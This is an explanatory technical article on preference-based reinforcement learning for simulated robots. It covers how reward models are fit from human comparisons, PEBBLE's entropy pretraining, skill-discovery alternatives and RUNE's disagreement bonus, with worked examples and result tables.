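# Intrinsic exploration in preference-based reinforcement learning and which behaviours humans judge

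## How an agent learns a reward from human comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program that acts in an environment, such as the controller of a simulated robot) when nobody has written a score for the task. A person watches short clips of the agent's behaviour two at a time and picks the better one. A learning algorithm fits a reward function to those choices, and the agent then trains to maximize the fitted reward.

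Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a score before training starts, and good scores are hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, so it can earn as much by covering the dirt as by removing it. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated two-legged walker trained on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons by the researchers, the same robot walked on both. Comparing also takes less skill than demonstrating, since a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a robot through one.

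### States, actions and rewards

Suppose the Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot described in *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020), has to learn to walk. Time runs in small discrete steps. The robot's state is its positions and velocities at one moment, described by 56 numbers. Its action is a set of commands to its twelve motors, three per leg, each a number between −1 and 1. The policy is the rule for choosing actions, a probability distribution over actions given the state, so the same state can lead to different movements. In practice the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters.

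The reward is a number that arrives after each step. For walking, the benchmark's own reward multiplies an uprightness term by a forward-velocity term, as *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes it, so a robot lying on its back earns little however hard it kicks. What the agent trains to increase is the expected return, the discounted sum of all rewards from the present step onwards:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

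The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. PEBBLE uses 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. For evaluation, Tassa and colleagues add up the rewards over an episode of 1,000 steps without discounting. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total cannot exceed 1,000.

Preference-based reinforcement learning leaves all of this in place except the origin of the reward.

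### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the loop that PEBBLE and its successors build on. As the Quadruped moves under its current policy, the program records its states and actions. The program then cuts this record into segments, which are short runs of consecutive states and actions, and shows a rater two of them as video clips, a pair called a query. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, while PEBBLE's segments on walking tasks have 50 steps, a twentieth of an episode.

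The rater can pick either clip, call a tie, or say that the two can't be compared. The program discards the query only in the last case. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, who averaged three to five seconds per query. Their instructions read: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Ant, another simulated four-legged robot, the contractors were told to judge first by whether the robot was standing upright and to use its speed to the right to break ties.

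Next comes the reward model, a neural network that takes in a state and an action and outputs a predicted reward, r̂. No rater ever supplies a number, so the fitting needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write σ¹ and σ² for the two segments. The predicted probability that the rater prefers the first is

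$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 over the first segment and 2 over the second. The chance that a human prefers the first is then e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 73%. Sums of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between them. The absolute level of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescale theirs before the agent trains on it. They compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning.

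Fitting then means adjusting the network until its predicted probabilities agree with the rater's answers as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all the answers so far:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \bigl( y \log p + (1 - y) \log (1 - p) \bigr)$$

In this loss, p is the probability, predicted by the formula above, that the rater prefers the first segment of a query, and y is the rater's actual answer, coded as 1 for the first segment, 0 for the second and one half for a tie. In the worked example, the loss increases by 0.31 if the rater chooses the first segment and by 1.31 if the rater chooses the second, so an answer that contradicts the prediction changes the network more.

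A single answer covers dozens of steps and doesn't show which of them led to the preference. The agent needs many answers over varied segments to distinguish, for example, a preference for standing upright from a preference for moving forward. If the upright robot were also the faster one in every pair, a reward for posture, a reward for speed and any mixture of the two could all predict the same choices.

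The agent now trains on r̂ as though it were the true reward. Its behaviour changes, which produces new segments for the rater to compare, and the loop repeats. On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues' agents performed nearly as well with 700 queries as agents that trained on the true reward. The feedback budget is the total number of queries the rater will answer in a run. Those queries have to be spread over training, because reward models that learned only from early behaviour did badly in the same paper's tests.

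### Old experience under a new reward

Every refit of the reward model changes the reward, which can cause problems for algorithms designed for a fixed one. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms, which learn only from experience the current policy has just produced and then discard it. These algorithms rarely train on outdated rewards, but the robot needs a lot of new experience.

Off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it, including steps from older policies. This uses experience far more efficiently, but it brings back the outdated rewards. Suppose the early reward model scored rocking on the spot at 0.8, and the rater's later answers favour stepping forward. The buffer still holds thousands of rocking movements labelled 0.8, and the agent keeps learning from them.

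PEBBLE addresses this by relabelling its buffer. After every update of the reward model, the program replaces each stored reward with the new model's prediction. The stored states and actions are still correct, and the rater has nothing extra to do. On the Quadruped's walking task, with 1,400 queries and ten runs, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling improved performance significantly. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had already used a buffer that held only observations and actions, with the reward model supplying the rewards.

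Past experience also supplies the clips for the queries. Whatever fills the store can therefore reach both the agent's training and the rater's screen.

### Scripted raters and standard tasks

Most experiments in this field replace the human rater with a scripted one, a program that adds up the task's true reward over each of the two segments and picks the segment with the larger total. For the Quadruped, it would multiply uprightness by forward velocity at each step and compare the totals. The agent receives only the resulting choices, not the rewards.

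*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, gives two reasons: testing many candidate algorithms on people would take too long, and a known true reward lets researchers measure how well the trained agent really does. For example, PEBBLE allows up to 50,000 queries on two of its robot-arm tasks. At three to five seconds an answer, one run would take a person between 42 and 69 hours, and the paper reports ten runs. PEBBLE's experiments with human raters needed at most an hour.

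A simple scripted rater can prefer one clip to another because of a difference too small for a person to see. Christiano and colleagues tried both human and scripted raters on their robotics tasks. Human answers were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where humans did clearly better, apparently because their instructions favoured upright robots. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found that existing methods lose much of their performance when raters make errors on similar clips. A result with a perfect scripted rater is good evidence that an algorithm can learn from correct answers, but it doesn't show whether people could have given those answers.

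Two collections of simulated tasks recur in this work. The DeepMind Control Suite, which includes the Quadruped, has bodies that must balance, walk, run or swim, and a few simple manipulation tasks. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a single simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or opening a drawer, and researchers usually report how often the arm succeeds. B-Pref takes tasks from both, and *PrefO2O* (2026) still tests on both.

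McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Meta-World+* that Meta-World's reward functions had changed without documentation, and that published comparisons had mixed results from the two versions. On the pick-and-place task, the older reward peaks at around 1,200 per step and the newer one at 10. Their evidence concerns other kinds of reinforcement learning, but a scripted rater bases its judgements directly on the reward function, so a new version could change those judgements as well as the score.

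### The rater sees only what the agent has done

A rater can judge only behaviour that the agent has produced. Wirth and colleagues describe a process in which the algorithm creates trajectories (full sequences of states and actions) and an expert evaluates them, with feedback only for the pairs the algorithm has queried. A query cannot include a clip of the Quadruped taking a step until the Quadruped has taken one. Christiano and colleagues also do not assume that an experimenter could place the robot in any state, because the robot could not reach randomly chosen states in so large a space.

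This limit is most severe at the start of training. A policy with random initial parameters sends roughly arbitrary commands to the motors, so the robot mostly twitches. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected 175 of their budgeted 700 comparisons from such a policy. Lee and colleagues argue in PEBBLE that these early queries are poor because the random policy visits too few kinds of state and moves so incoherently that a human would probably find its behaviour hard to judge. Even a flawless judge comparing two twitching robots can reveal only which twitching is better. The reward model may learn something about posture from that answer, but it learns almost nothing about a walking gait, so its predictions about walking are extrapolations.

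Ibarz and colleagues described the lack of variety in 2018 and tried to fix it with demonstrations. An expert first played the game, the agent learned to imitate the expert, and the first clips came from the resulting policy. The usual loop followed. They tested the method on nine Atari games, mostly with scripted raters. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone, and adding demonstrations helped greatly. In Q*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Demonstrations gave no significant benefit in most of the other games, and they made performance worse in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly.

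Monotonous clips could explain the failures in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. So could the games themselves, which the team chose because they are very hard to explore without demonstrations. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. Muddled human judgement cannot be the cause, because the raters in these runs were scripts.

Demonstrations also need someone who can perform the task. Few people could control twelve leg motors by hand, and Christiano and colleagues wanted comparisons for just such non-human bodies. The cold start remains a problem. *UBP2* (2026) describes earlier methods that collect a batch of seed interactions before choosing informative queries, or that rely on human demonstrations before reward learning begins.

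PEBBLE instead gives the agent an intrinsic reward for visiting varied states before the first query. The agent computes this reward itself, without any human judgement. The intrinsic reward influences the learned reward indirectly, by affecting the agent's experience. A selection step chooses which parts of that experience become queries, and a rater answers them. The agent then trains on a reward learned from those answers.

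## Pretraining for varied states and the first comparisons

PEBBLE's pretraining takes up the first 10,000 steps of a run. The robot has no task yet and is rewarded only for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The rater then answers the first queries about whatever the robot did during pretraining.

Pretraining is short. For the Quadruped it lasts ten episodes, enough for 200 non-overlapping clips of 50 steps. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE up to 2,000 queries on this robot, in sessions of 200. Each query compares two clips, so the first session needs 400, twice as many as fit in the pretraining record without overlap. Clips drawn at random would cover about 86% of everything the robot did during pretraining.

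### State entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Write p(s) for the probability of finding the robot in state s at a randomly chosen moment. The state entropy is

$$H(s) = -\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}[\log p(s)]$$

State entropy is the average of −log p(s), which is larger for rarer states. It is highest when all states are equally common. For example, a hypothetical robot with only four postures that lies flat 97% of the time and spends 1% in each of the other three has a state entropy of about 0.17. If it divides its time equally among the four, its entropy is log 4, or about 1.39, the maximum.

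PEBBLE trains its agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that includes a bonus for random actions. But random actions don't guarantee varied states. A robot lying on its back can try every possible motor command and still not get up. Standing up takes a coordinated sequence of commands, which a reward for new states can reinforce.

The Quadruped's states are continuous, and nobody has a formula for p(s). Singh, Misra and colleagues (2003), in *Nearest Neighbor Estimates of Entropy*, estimated entropy from a sample of points alone, using the fact that points in a crowded region have close neighbours. Suppose the record holds N states, each a list of q numbers. Let ρᵢ be the distance from state sᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number fixed in advance. A ball of radius ρᵢ around sᵢ reaches k of the other states, so a rough estimate of the density there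 is the fraction k/N divided by the ball's volume:

$$\hat p(s_i) = \frac{k}{N} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(q/2+1)}{\pi^{q/2}\,\rho_i^{\,q}}$$

The gamma function Γ comes from the formula for the volume of a ball in q dimensions. Averaging −log p̂ over the record gives the entropy estimate, with a correction Cₖ that depends only on k:

$$\hat H(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{N\,\pi^{q/2}\,\rho_i^{\,q}}{k\,\Gamma(q/2+1)} + C_k = \frac{q}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \rho_i + \text{constant}$$

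For a record of a given length, everything in the constant is the same wherever the robot goes. Only the distances depend on its behaviour. PEBBLE therefore drops the rest and uses a single term of the sum as the reward for a single state:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

Here sₜᵏ is the k-th nearest neighbour of sₜ. The reward itself only approximates the estimate, because it ignores that a new state can also shorten older states' distances to their own k-th nearest neighbours. Because of the logarithm, doubling a distance from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much reward as doubling it from 5 to 10.

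### From an empty buffer to the first session

At the start, the policy network has random parameters and the replay buffer is empty. After each action, the program measures the distance from the new state to every state in the buffer, computes the intrinsic reward and stores the step. It also updates the policy with SAC, just as it would for a task reward. Lee and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which keeps its scale steady as the buffer fills. When the robot keeps returning to the same region, for example by lying flat, each new state is closer to its neighbours in the buffer and the reward soon falls.

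Later work has mostly kept this phase the same length. *SURF* (2022), a method built on PEBBLE, also uses 10,000 steps. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists 9,000 for most tasks and 2,000 for the Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. B-Pref uses 32,000 for an on-policy learner.

After pretraining, PEBBLE resets the critic, or Q-network, and the only network it keeps is the policy, according to Cheng and colleagues. The critic is the part of SAC that predicts the expected return after an action, and SAC uses those predictions to improve the policy. Resetting it makes sense because the old critic had learned to predict future novelty. PEBBLE also keeps the buffer, whose stored movements remain useful after relabelling.

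In B-Pref's pseudocode, the first feedback session comes straight after pretraining and uses the same sampling step as every later one. That step might choose pairs of clips at random, or pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. In the first session, the reward models haven't been trained on any answers, so any disagreement comes from their random starting weights, and the rater's preferences can't yet affect which clips appear. The intrinsic reward therefore has more influence on the clips in this session than in any later one, when the buffer also holds behaviour that the agent learned from the rater's answers.

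### Different by which measure?

A robot's state mixes positions, angles and speeds, and Euclidean distance adds up their squared differences regardless of units. In a constructed example, one new state differs from its k-th neighbour only by 0.1 m in torso position, and another differs only by 2 rad/s in joint speed. The first state's reward is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, and the second's is log 2 ≈ 0.7. Raw distance therefore gives a larger reward to fast limb movement than to moving the body. If a state differs in both ways, the distance is √(0.1² + 2²), or about 2.002, and the change in torso position adds roughly 0.001 to the reward.

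Recording the position in centimetres reverses the order, since the same displacement now earns log 10 = 2.3. PEBBLE's normalisation doesn't correct for this, because it divides the finished reward by one number and leaves the relative weight of metres and radians per second unchanged. Some state descriptions for walking tasks leave out the robot's position on the floor because a gait is the same anywhere, and crossing the room then earns no reward in itself.

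The example shows that how varied the behaviour counts as depends on how variety is measured, as well as on the behaviour itself. It doesn't prove that the Quadruped spends its pretraining flailing, because real robots can't change one coordinate at a time. To a rater watching the clips, the most obvious thing may be whether the robot is upright, but that can be just one of dozens of numbers used to calculate the distance. Two clips of the same helpless kicking can be far apart by that measure because the joints move at different speeds.

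With camera images the problem gets worse, because a small shift of the robot changes many pixels and a meaningful change of posture may alter few. Two methods from 2021 therefore measure distance after an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers. APT, which Liu and Abbeel introduced in *Behavior from the Void*, learns its encoder by contrastive training: two altered copies of the same image should get similar codes, and different images should get different ones. RE3, from *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* by Seo, Chen and colleagues, uses an encoder with random weights and never trains it. (RE3 can also keep its bonus on while the agent learns a task, whereas PEBBLE's stops before the first query.)

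With either a contrastive or a random encoder, the agent's reward still depends on how images are represented. If contrastive training shifts images sideways, the encoder learns to treat these shifts as unimportant, and the agent gets little reward for producing them. A random encoder isn't trained to ignore these shifts, but nothing in it favours the differences a rater would care about.

### Did pretraining help?

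The main evidence is an ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a method with and without one component. In the Quadruped experiment that tested relabelling, Lee and colleagues also added pretraining to a version of PEBBLE that already relabelled its buffer, and the robot learned faster and reached a higher final score. They attributed the gain to more diverse behaviour in the queries, which lets the teacher convey more and so gives a better-shaped reward.

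They also added pretraining to Preference PPO, which is their version of Christiano and colleagues' method and uses the on-policy algorithm PPO. Pretraining helped on the Quadruped and on the Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, so the benefit isn't limited to SAC or to relabelling.

A script rated the clips in these experiments. It compares two incoherent clips as accurately as two coherent ones, so the improvement can't have come from clips that were easier to judge. The ablation therefore doesn't test whether pretraining makes the first clips easier for people to judge, and it can't confirm the paper's explanation of the gain.

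### Better questions or a better start

Besides changing the queries, pretraining lets the robot begin its task with a policy that can already move and a buffer of varied steps that relabelling turns into training data. Either advantage could raise the final score even if the rater had compared only random twitches. For example, a robot that has learned to get off its back will probably walk sooner under any reward for walking.

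Pretraining might give an agent a head start, so for a fair comparison in B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave the same pretraining to SAC and PPO agents that trained on the true reward. Because these agents don't use preference queries, pretraining can help them only through the policy or the data.

B-Pref's pseudocode empties an on-policy learner's buffer after each round, so a large stock of reusable movements can't explain the lasting gain with Preference PPO, though a better starting policy still could.

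B-Pref also varied the size of the first query session, doubling it in one schedule and halving it in another while keeping the total number of queries fixed. Neither schedule brought a large gain over equal sessions in most environments. If clips from pretraining were unusually informative, one might expect the doubled session to help. But it also leaves fewer queries for later behaviour, which the reward model must also be trained on, so the lack of a large gain is weak evidence against the authors' explanation.

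Cheng and colleagues pretrained agents for 20,000 steps on the Walker and Quadruped walking tasks, then trained them with a scripted rater that gave the wrong answer 30% of the time. The agents' scores dropped sharply when task training began. They attribute the drop to resetting the critic, because the new critic learns from a reward model distorted by wrong answers, and its bad predictions then pull the policy away from what it learned in pretraining. If the policy loses what it learned that quickly, a better starting policy explains less of any lasting benefit from pretraining. PEBBLE's ablation used correct answers, however, so the head start may have survived there.

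A direct test would swap clips between runs. One robot would pretrain for 10,000 steps to produce a varied record, and another would follow a random policy for equally long to produce a monotonous one. The experimenter would then combine starting points and first queries in all four ways:

| Agent starts with | First queries from the random record | First queries from the pretraining record |
|---|---|---|
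| Random policy and its buffer | No pretraining | Better clips only |
| Pretrained policy and its buffer | Better start only | PEBBLE |

PEBBLE's ablation fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells. In the full design, the difference between the columns measures the value of the clips, and the difference between the rows measures the value of the start. Two more groups, with the pretrained policy and an empty buffer, would separate the effect of the policy from that of the data. Every group needs the same rater, feedback budget and total number of steps.

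Final scores alone wouldn't separate these advantages, because from the second session onwards the clips come from the agent's own behaviour, and an agent that starts better will move better and produce better clips. The experimenter should therefore also test each reward model immediately after the first session, on a common set of clip pairs that includes some competent walking and for which the script provides the correct answers. If the reward model learns more from the varied record, it should predict these answers more accurately before any agent has trained on it. Having people answer some of the same first queries would test whether pretraining makes clips easier to judge.

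### Novelty as the first learned reward

Cheng and colleagues proposed a "warm start" to remedy the drop in performance. During pretraining, their program also trains the reward model to predict the intrinsic reward. To match the range of the reward model's output, the program subtracts the average from each intrinsic reward, divides by three standard deviations and clips the result to between −1 and 1. When the queries begin, the agent can keep its critic as well as its policy, because the reward model is initially consistent with both.

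*RIME* pairs the warm start with an error filter, which discards answers that contradict the reward model strongly and reverses those that contradict it most. The ablation covers the Walker, scored by episode return, and a robot-arm task of pressing a button, scored by percentage of successes. These are means and standard deviations over five runs:

| Version | Walker, 10% wrong answers | Walker, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
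|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93.1 ± 10.6 | 22.0 ± 13.8 |
| Warm start only | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 92.7 ± 11.8 | 25.8 ± 16.2 |
| Error filter only | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97.2 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 26.5 |
| Both | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

The warm start alone brings only small gains, less than the spread between runs. Added to the filter, it raises the Walker's score by 221 points at the lower error rate and by 284 at the higher one. Cheng and colleagues point out that the filter detects wrong answers poorly early on, when the reward model has seen little data, and that a better initial model helps. All four versions include pretraining, so the table doesn't isolate its effect.

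The warm start also changes how the intrinsic reward affects the learned one. In PEBBLE, novelty affects the reward model only through the clips that people see. With a warm start, the reward model already imitates the novelty bonus before any rater has answered a query. The answers then have to overwrite what it learned, which they can do directly only for behaviour that appears in the queries. Elsewhere, some of the higher reward for unusual states could persist. The warm start also affects which queries raters see, because *RIME* picks those on which its reward models disagree. In the first session, the models would disagree about how novel a movement was.

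### Replacing varied states with distinct skills

Entropy pretraining is still in use. *PRIMT* (2025), which adds feedback from pretrained AI models to preference learning, builds every method it compares on PEBBLE and keeps the entropy phase. Others have tried to replace it, including Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), who argue in *S-EPOA* that policies trained for state entropy explore without producing clearly distinct behaviours, so human raters may struggle to tell the clips apart.

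The invented robot with four postures illustrates their complaint precisely. Suppose it changes posture constantly, so that every clip contains all four in equal shares. Its state entropy is log 4, the maximum, yet any two clips look much the same. Suppose instead that it holds a single posture throughout each clip and uses each posture in a quarter of the clips. The entropy is still log 4, but most pairs of clips look obviously different. State entropy depends on the whole pool of states, regardless of how they are grouped into clips, but a rater sees them only in clips.

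Skill discovery rewards the grouping. The policy receives an extra input z, a code for a skill, and should behave differently for different codes. The usual objective is the mutual information between states and skills, meaning how much a state reveals about which skill produced it:

$$I(s;z) = H(s) - H(s \mid z)$$

H(s) is the same state entropy as before. H(s|z) is the entropy of the states within a single skill, so subtracting it rewards consistency within each skill. If the constantly changing robot does the same thing under every code, H(s|z) is also log 4 and the mutual information is zero. If each of four codes produces its own posture, H(s|z) is zero and the mutual information is log 4.

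A typical intrinsic reward for this objective is

$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s)$$

where q is a learned model of which states each skill visits. The reward is high for a state that is typical of the current skill and rare overall. For their main experiments, Mu and colleagues used a skill-discovery method called APS and gave the −log p(s) part extra weight to encourage exploration. Their replacement thus keeps the drive towards varied states and adds a demand for consistency within each skill.

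After pretraining, the program can build a query from two different skills. It also estimates how well each skill would score under the current reward model, and the agent continues with the one that has the highest estimate. This gives the agent a larger head start than PEBBLE does. For example, if one of the Quadruped's skills is a crawl, a few answers favouring forward movement could be enough to select it, and the agent would then start its task training from there.

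In Mu and colleagues' ablation on the Quadruped's running task, skill pretraining improved performance considerably, whether the program chose queries by disagreement or by their own selection rule. Replacing APS with either of two other skill-discovery methods, DIAYN or CIC, gave similar results. But the versions without skill pretraining had no pretraining at all, so the experiment doesn't show that skill pretraining is better than PEBBLE's entropy phase.

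The comparison with *SURF* is closer, because *SURF* uses PEBBLE's pretraining and shares a data-augmentation technique with *S-EPOA*. With 500 queries, *S-EPOA* scored 444 ± 39 and *SURF* scored 404 ± 116. With 2,000 queries, the scores were 507 ± 19 and 488 ± 22. *S-EPOA*'s averages are higher, but the differences are modest relative to the variation between runs, and the two methods also select queries differently. Without data augmentation, *S-EPOA* and the baselines did similarly badly.

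The simulated rater in these experiments is more realistic than a perfect one, though perhaps not for the first comparisons. It answers at random when the total rewards of the two full trajectories behind a query differ by less than a set fraction (30% in the ablation) of the recent average. Early averages are low, so the threshold is too. If two robots that both perform badly score 10 and 15 and the recent average is 12.5, the difference of 5 exceeds the threshold of 3.75 and the rater answers correctly. A person watching them probably couldn't tell which was better, so the simulation may understate the value of distinct behaviour at the start.

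Skills can differ from one another and still be useless. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) argues that unsupervised methods ignore the context in which the agent acts. Its method learns from human preferences and optimises for them alongside skill diversity. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) also brings human feedback into skill discovery. In both papers, people's feedback influences which behaviours the agent discovers, whereas in PEBBLE the agent finishes its undirected exploration before anyone judges its behaviour.

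## Exploring where reward models disagree

PEBBLE rewards exploration only before the first query, so the rater's answers can't steer that exploration. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) introduced RUNE, which adds a bonus that starts with the first answers and depends on them. RUNE trains several reward models on the same answers and gives the agent a little extra reward wherever their predictions differ. It runs on top of PEBBLE, after 9,000 steps of entropy pretraining.

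The reward models should agree about behaviour the rater has often judged and disagree about behaviour the rater has rarely or never judged. An agent that seeks out disagreement should therefore produce clips that are very useful for training the reward models.

### One reward from three predictions

RUNE uses three reward models with the same architecture. They start from different random weights and train on the same answers, in different random batches. For any state and action, each model predicts a reward between −1 and 1. The mean of the three predictions is the learned reward, and their standard deviation is the bonus:

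$$r_t^{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

The weight β starts at 0.05 and shrinks by the fraction ρ at every training step. PEBBLE already averaged three reward models in these experiments, so RUNE needs no extra networks.

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. For pulling the handle, the models predict rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.60 and a spread of 0.08. For pushing the drawer from the side, which the rater has hardly seen, they predict 0.9, −0.8 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.10 and a spread of 0.70. At the initial β, the totals are 0.604 and 0.135, so the agent still prefers pulling the handle.

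The bonus favours the push by only 0.031, so it could reverse the order only if the two means were less than 0.031 apart. Three numbers between −1 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.94, so the bonus never exceeds about 0.05 per step. It therefore matters mainly when actions have nearly equal means, which may be common early in training, when the reward models have learned little.

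After each feedback session, the three reward models train on the enlarged set of answers. The program then relabels the replay buffer as PEBBLE does, updating both the mean and the spread of the predicted rewards. Liang and colleagues also use disagreement between the models to pick queries from the buffer, so it affects both what the robot does and which parts of its behaviour the rater sees.

### How the bonus differs from novelty

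A state-entropy bonus rewards any unusual state, including an unusual way of falling over. RUNE's bonus can shrink for behaviour that the rater has clearly rejected. If the rater has often judged against a robot kicking on its back, all three reward models will probably give kicking a low reward, so the spread of their predictions will be small. A new pattern of kicks could still get a large entropy bonus. Liang and colleagues describe RUNE's exploration as aligned with the teacher's preferences, which is true in this limited sense. However, the spread doesn't show whether a behaviour is good or bad, so a terrible behaviour gets the same bonus as an excellent one if the models disagree equally about both.

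The two bonuses also fade for different reasons. The entropy bonus for a state falls as the robot keeps returning to it. But RUNE's reward models don't change between feedback sessions, so the spread at a given state stays the same however often the robot returns. The robot can keep collecting the bonus from one uncertain behaviour until the next session, which fills the buffer with many similar clips. Only new answers reduce the spread, so if β didn't shrink, the bonus would keep drawing the robot towards behaviour nobody will judge once the feedback budget runs out.

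Liang and colleagues tested three decay rates. Their settings list an interaction time of 10,000 steps. If that is the gap between sessions, the rates have very different effects:

| ρ | Steps until β halves | β after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 690 | 0.000002 |
| 0.0001 | about 6,900 | 0.018 |
| 0.00001 | about 69,000 | 0.045 |

At the fastest decay rate, the bonus has almost disappeared before the second session, so it can directly influence only the behaviour that follows the first answers. At the slowest rate, it lasts through many sessions and can keep encouraging exploration where the reward models disagree, even as those areas change.

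### Success rates on the robot arm

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World with a scripted rater that made no mistakes. They added it to PEBBLE on six tasks and to Preference PPO on a seventh, pressing a button. These are the final success rates at the larger of two feedback budgets, with means and standard deviations over five runs:

| Task | Queries | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
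| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Button Press (Preference PPO) | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 |

When the number of queries was halved, RUNE had a higher average than PEBBLE on all seven tasks. On Door Close, for example, PEBBLE fell to 0.8 ± 0.4 while RUNE stayed at 1.

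None of these differences is large compared with the variation between runs. At both budgets and on every task, the ranges of one standard deviation around the two means overlap. On Door Unlock, for example, the ranges are 0.24 to 1.08 and 0.40 to 1.20. Five runs give 0.8 ± 0.4 when four always succeed and one always fails, so the apparent jump from 80% to 100% on Sweep Into may be due to one failed run.

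The consistent direction is better evidence than any single row, but Liang and colleagues tried three values of ρ for RUNE and reported the best results, whereas PEBBLE kept its original settings. If they chose ρ separately for each task using the same runs they reported, luck alone would favour RUNE. With a standard deviation of 0.4 over five runs, the best of three equally good settings would come out about 0.15 too high on average, which is roughly the whole gain on Door Unlock. If all three settings were only as good as PEBBLE, the best of them would still beat it on all seven tasks about 13% of the time.

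Two ablations tested how much RUNE depends on its settings. On Door Open, ensembles of three, five and seven reward models learned about equally fast. Three models may be enough, or the extra ones may mostly make the same errors as the first three. On Window Close, Liang and colleagues cut each session from 50 queries to 10. PEBBLE's final success rate dropped sharply, while RUNE's stayed high. This fits the idea that exploration makes scarce answers more useful, though the result comes from one task with five runs. RUNE's learned reward was also closer to the true one than PEBBLE's, as measured by EPIC distance.

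### Does it matter what the agent is curious about?

RUNE could help simply because any exploration helps. To test this, Liang and colleagues added three other bonuses to PEBBLE, each with the same initial weight of 0.05 and the same choice of decay rates:

- The state-entropy bonus paid for the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in a random sample of 512 states from the buffer. It continued PEBBLE's pretraining drive, without the logarithm, while the agent learned its task.
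- The dynamics-disagreement bonus used five networks that predicted the next state from the current state and action. It paid for the variance of their predictions.
- ICM, short for intrinsic curiosity module, used one such network and paid for its prediction error.

All three sped up PEBBLE's learning on various tasks, and RUNE learned faster than any of them on every task compared. The result for state entropy suggests PEBBLE stops exploring too early, since the same kind of intrinsic reward still helped after the rater had begun answering.

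RUNE's lead over the other bonuses is harder to interpret because the bonuses have different scales. An initial weight of 0.05 limits RUNE's bonus to about 0.05 per step, but bonuses based on distances between states or errors in predicting states have no such limit. The same weight could make one bonus negligible and let another dominate the learned reward. A fairer comparison would tune each bonus's initial weight separately, or first rescale all the bonuses to the same typical size.

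### RUNE as a baseline

Later papers tested RUNE against their own methods. Their authors had no particular reason to favour it over PEBBLE, which makes comparisons between the two especially useful. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, ran both on six Meta-World tasks. They also added RUNE to Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), a method that adjusts its reward model partly according to how well the agent's critic performs. The table shows success percentages after a million steps, averaged over five runs with a scripted rater:

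| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE | MRN | MRN with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 82 | 54 | 60 | 76 |
| Window Close | 60 | 80 | 66 | 80 |
| Handle Press | 42 | 58 | 62 | 76 |
| Window Open | 20 | 60 | 44 | 78 |
| Door Open | 60 | 60 | 38 | 42 |
| Door Unlock | 52 | 48 | 52 | 66 |
| Average | 53 | 60 | 54 | 70 |

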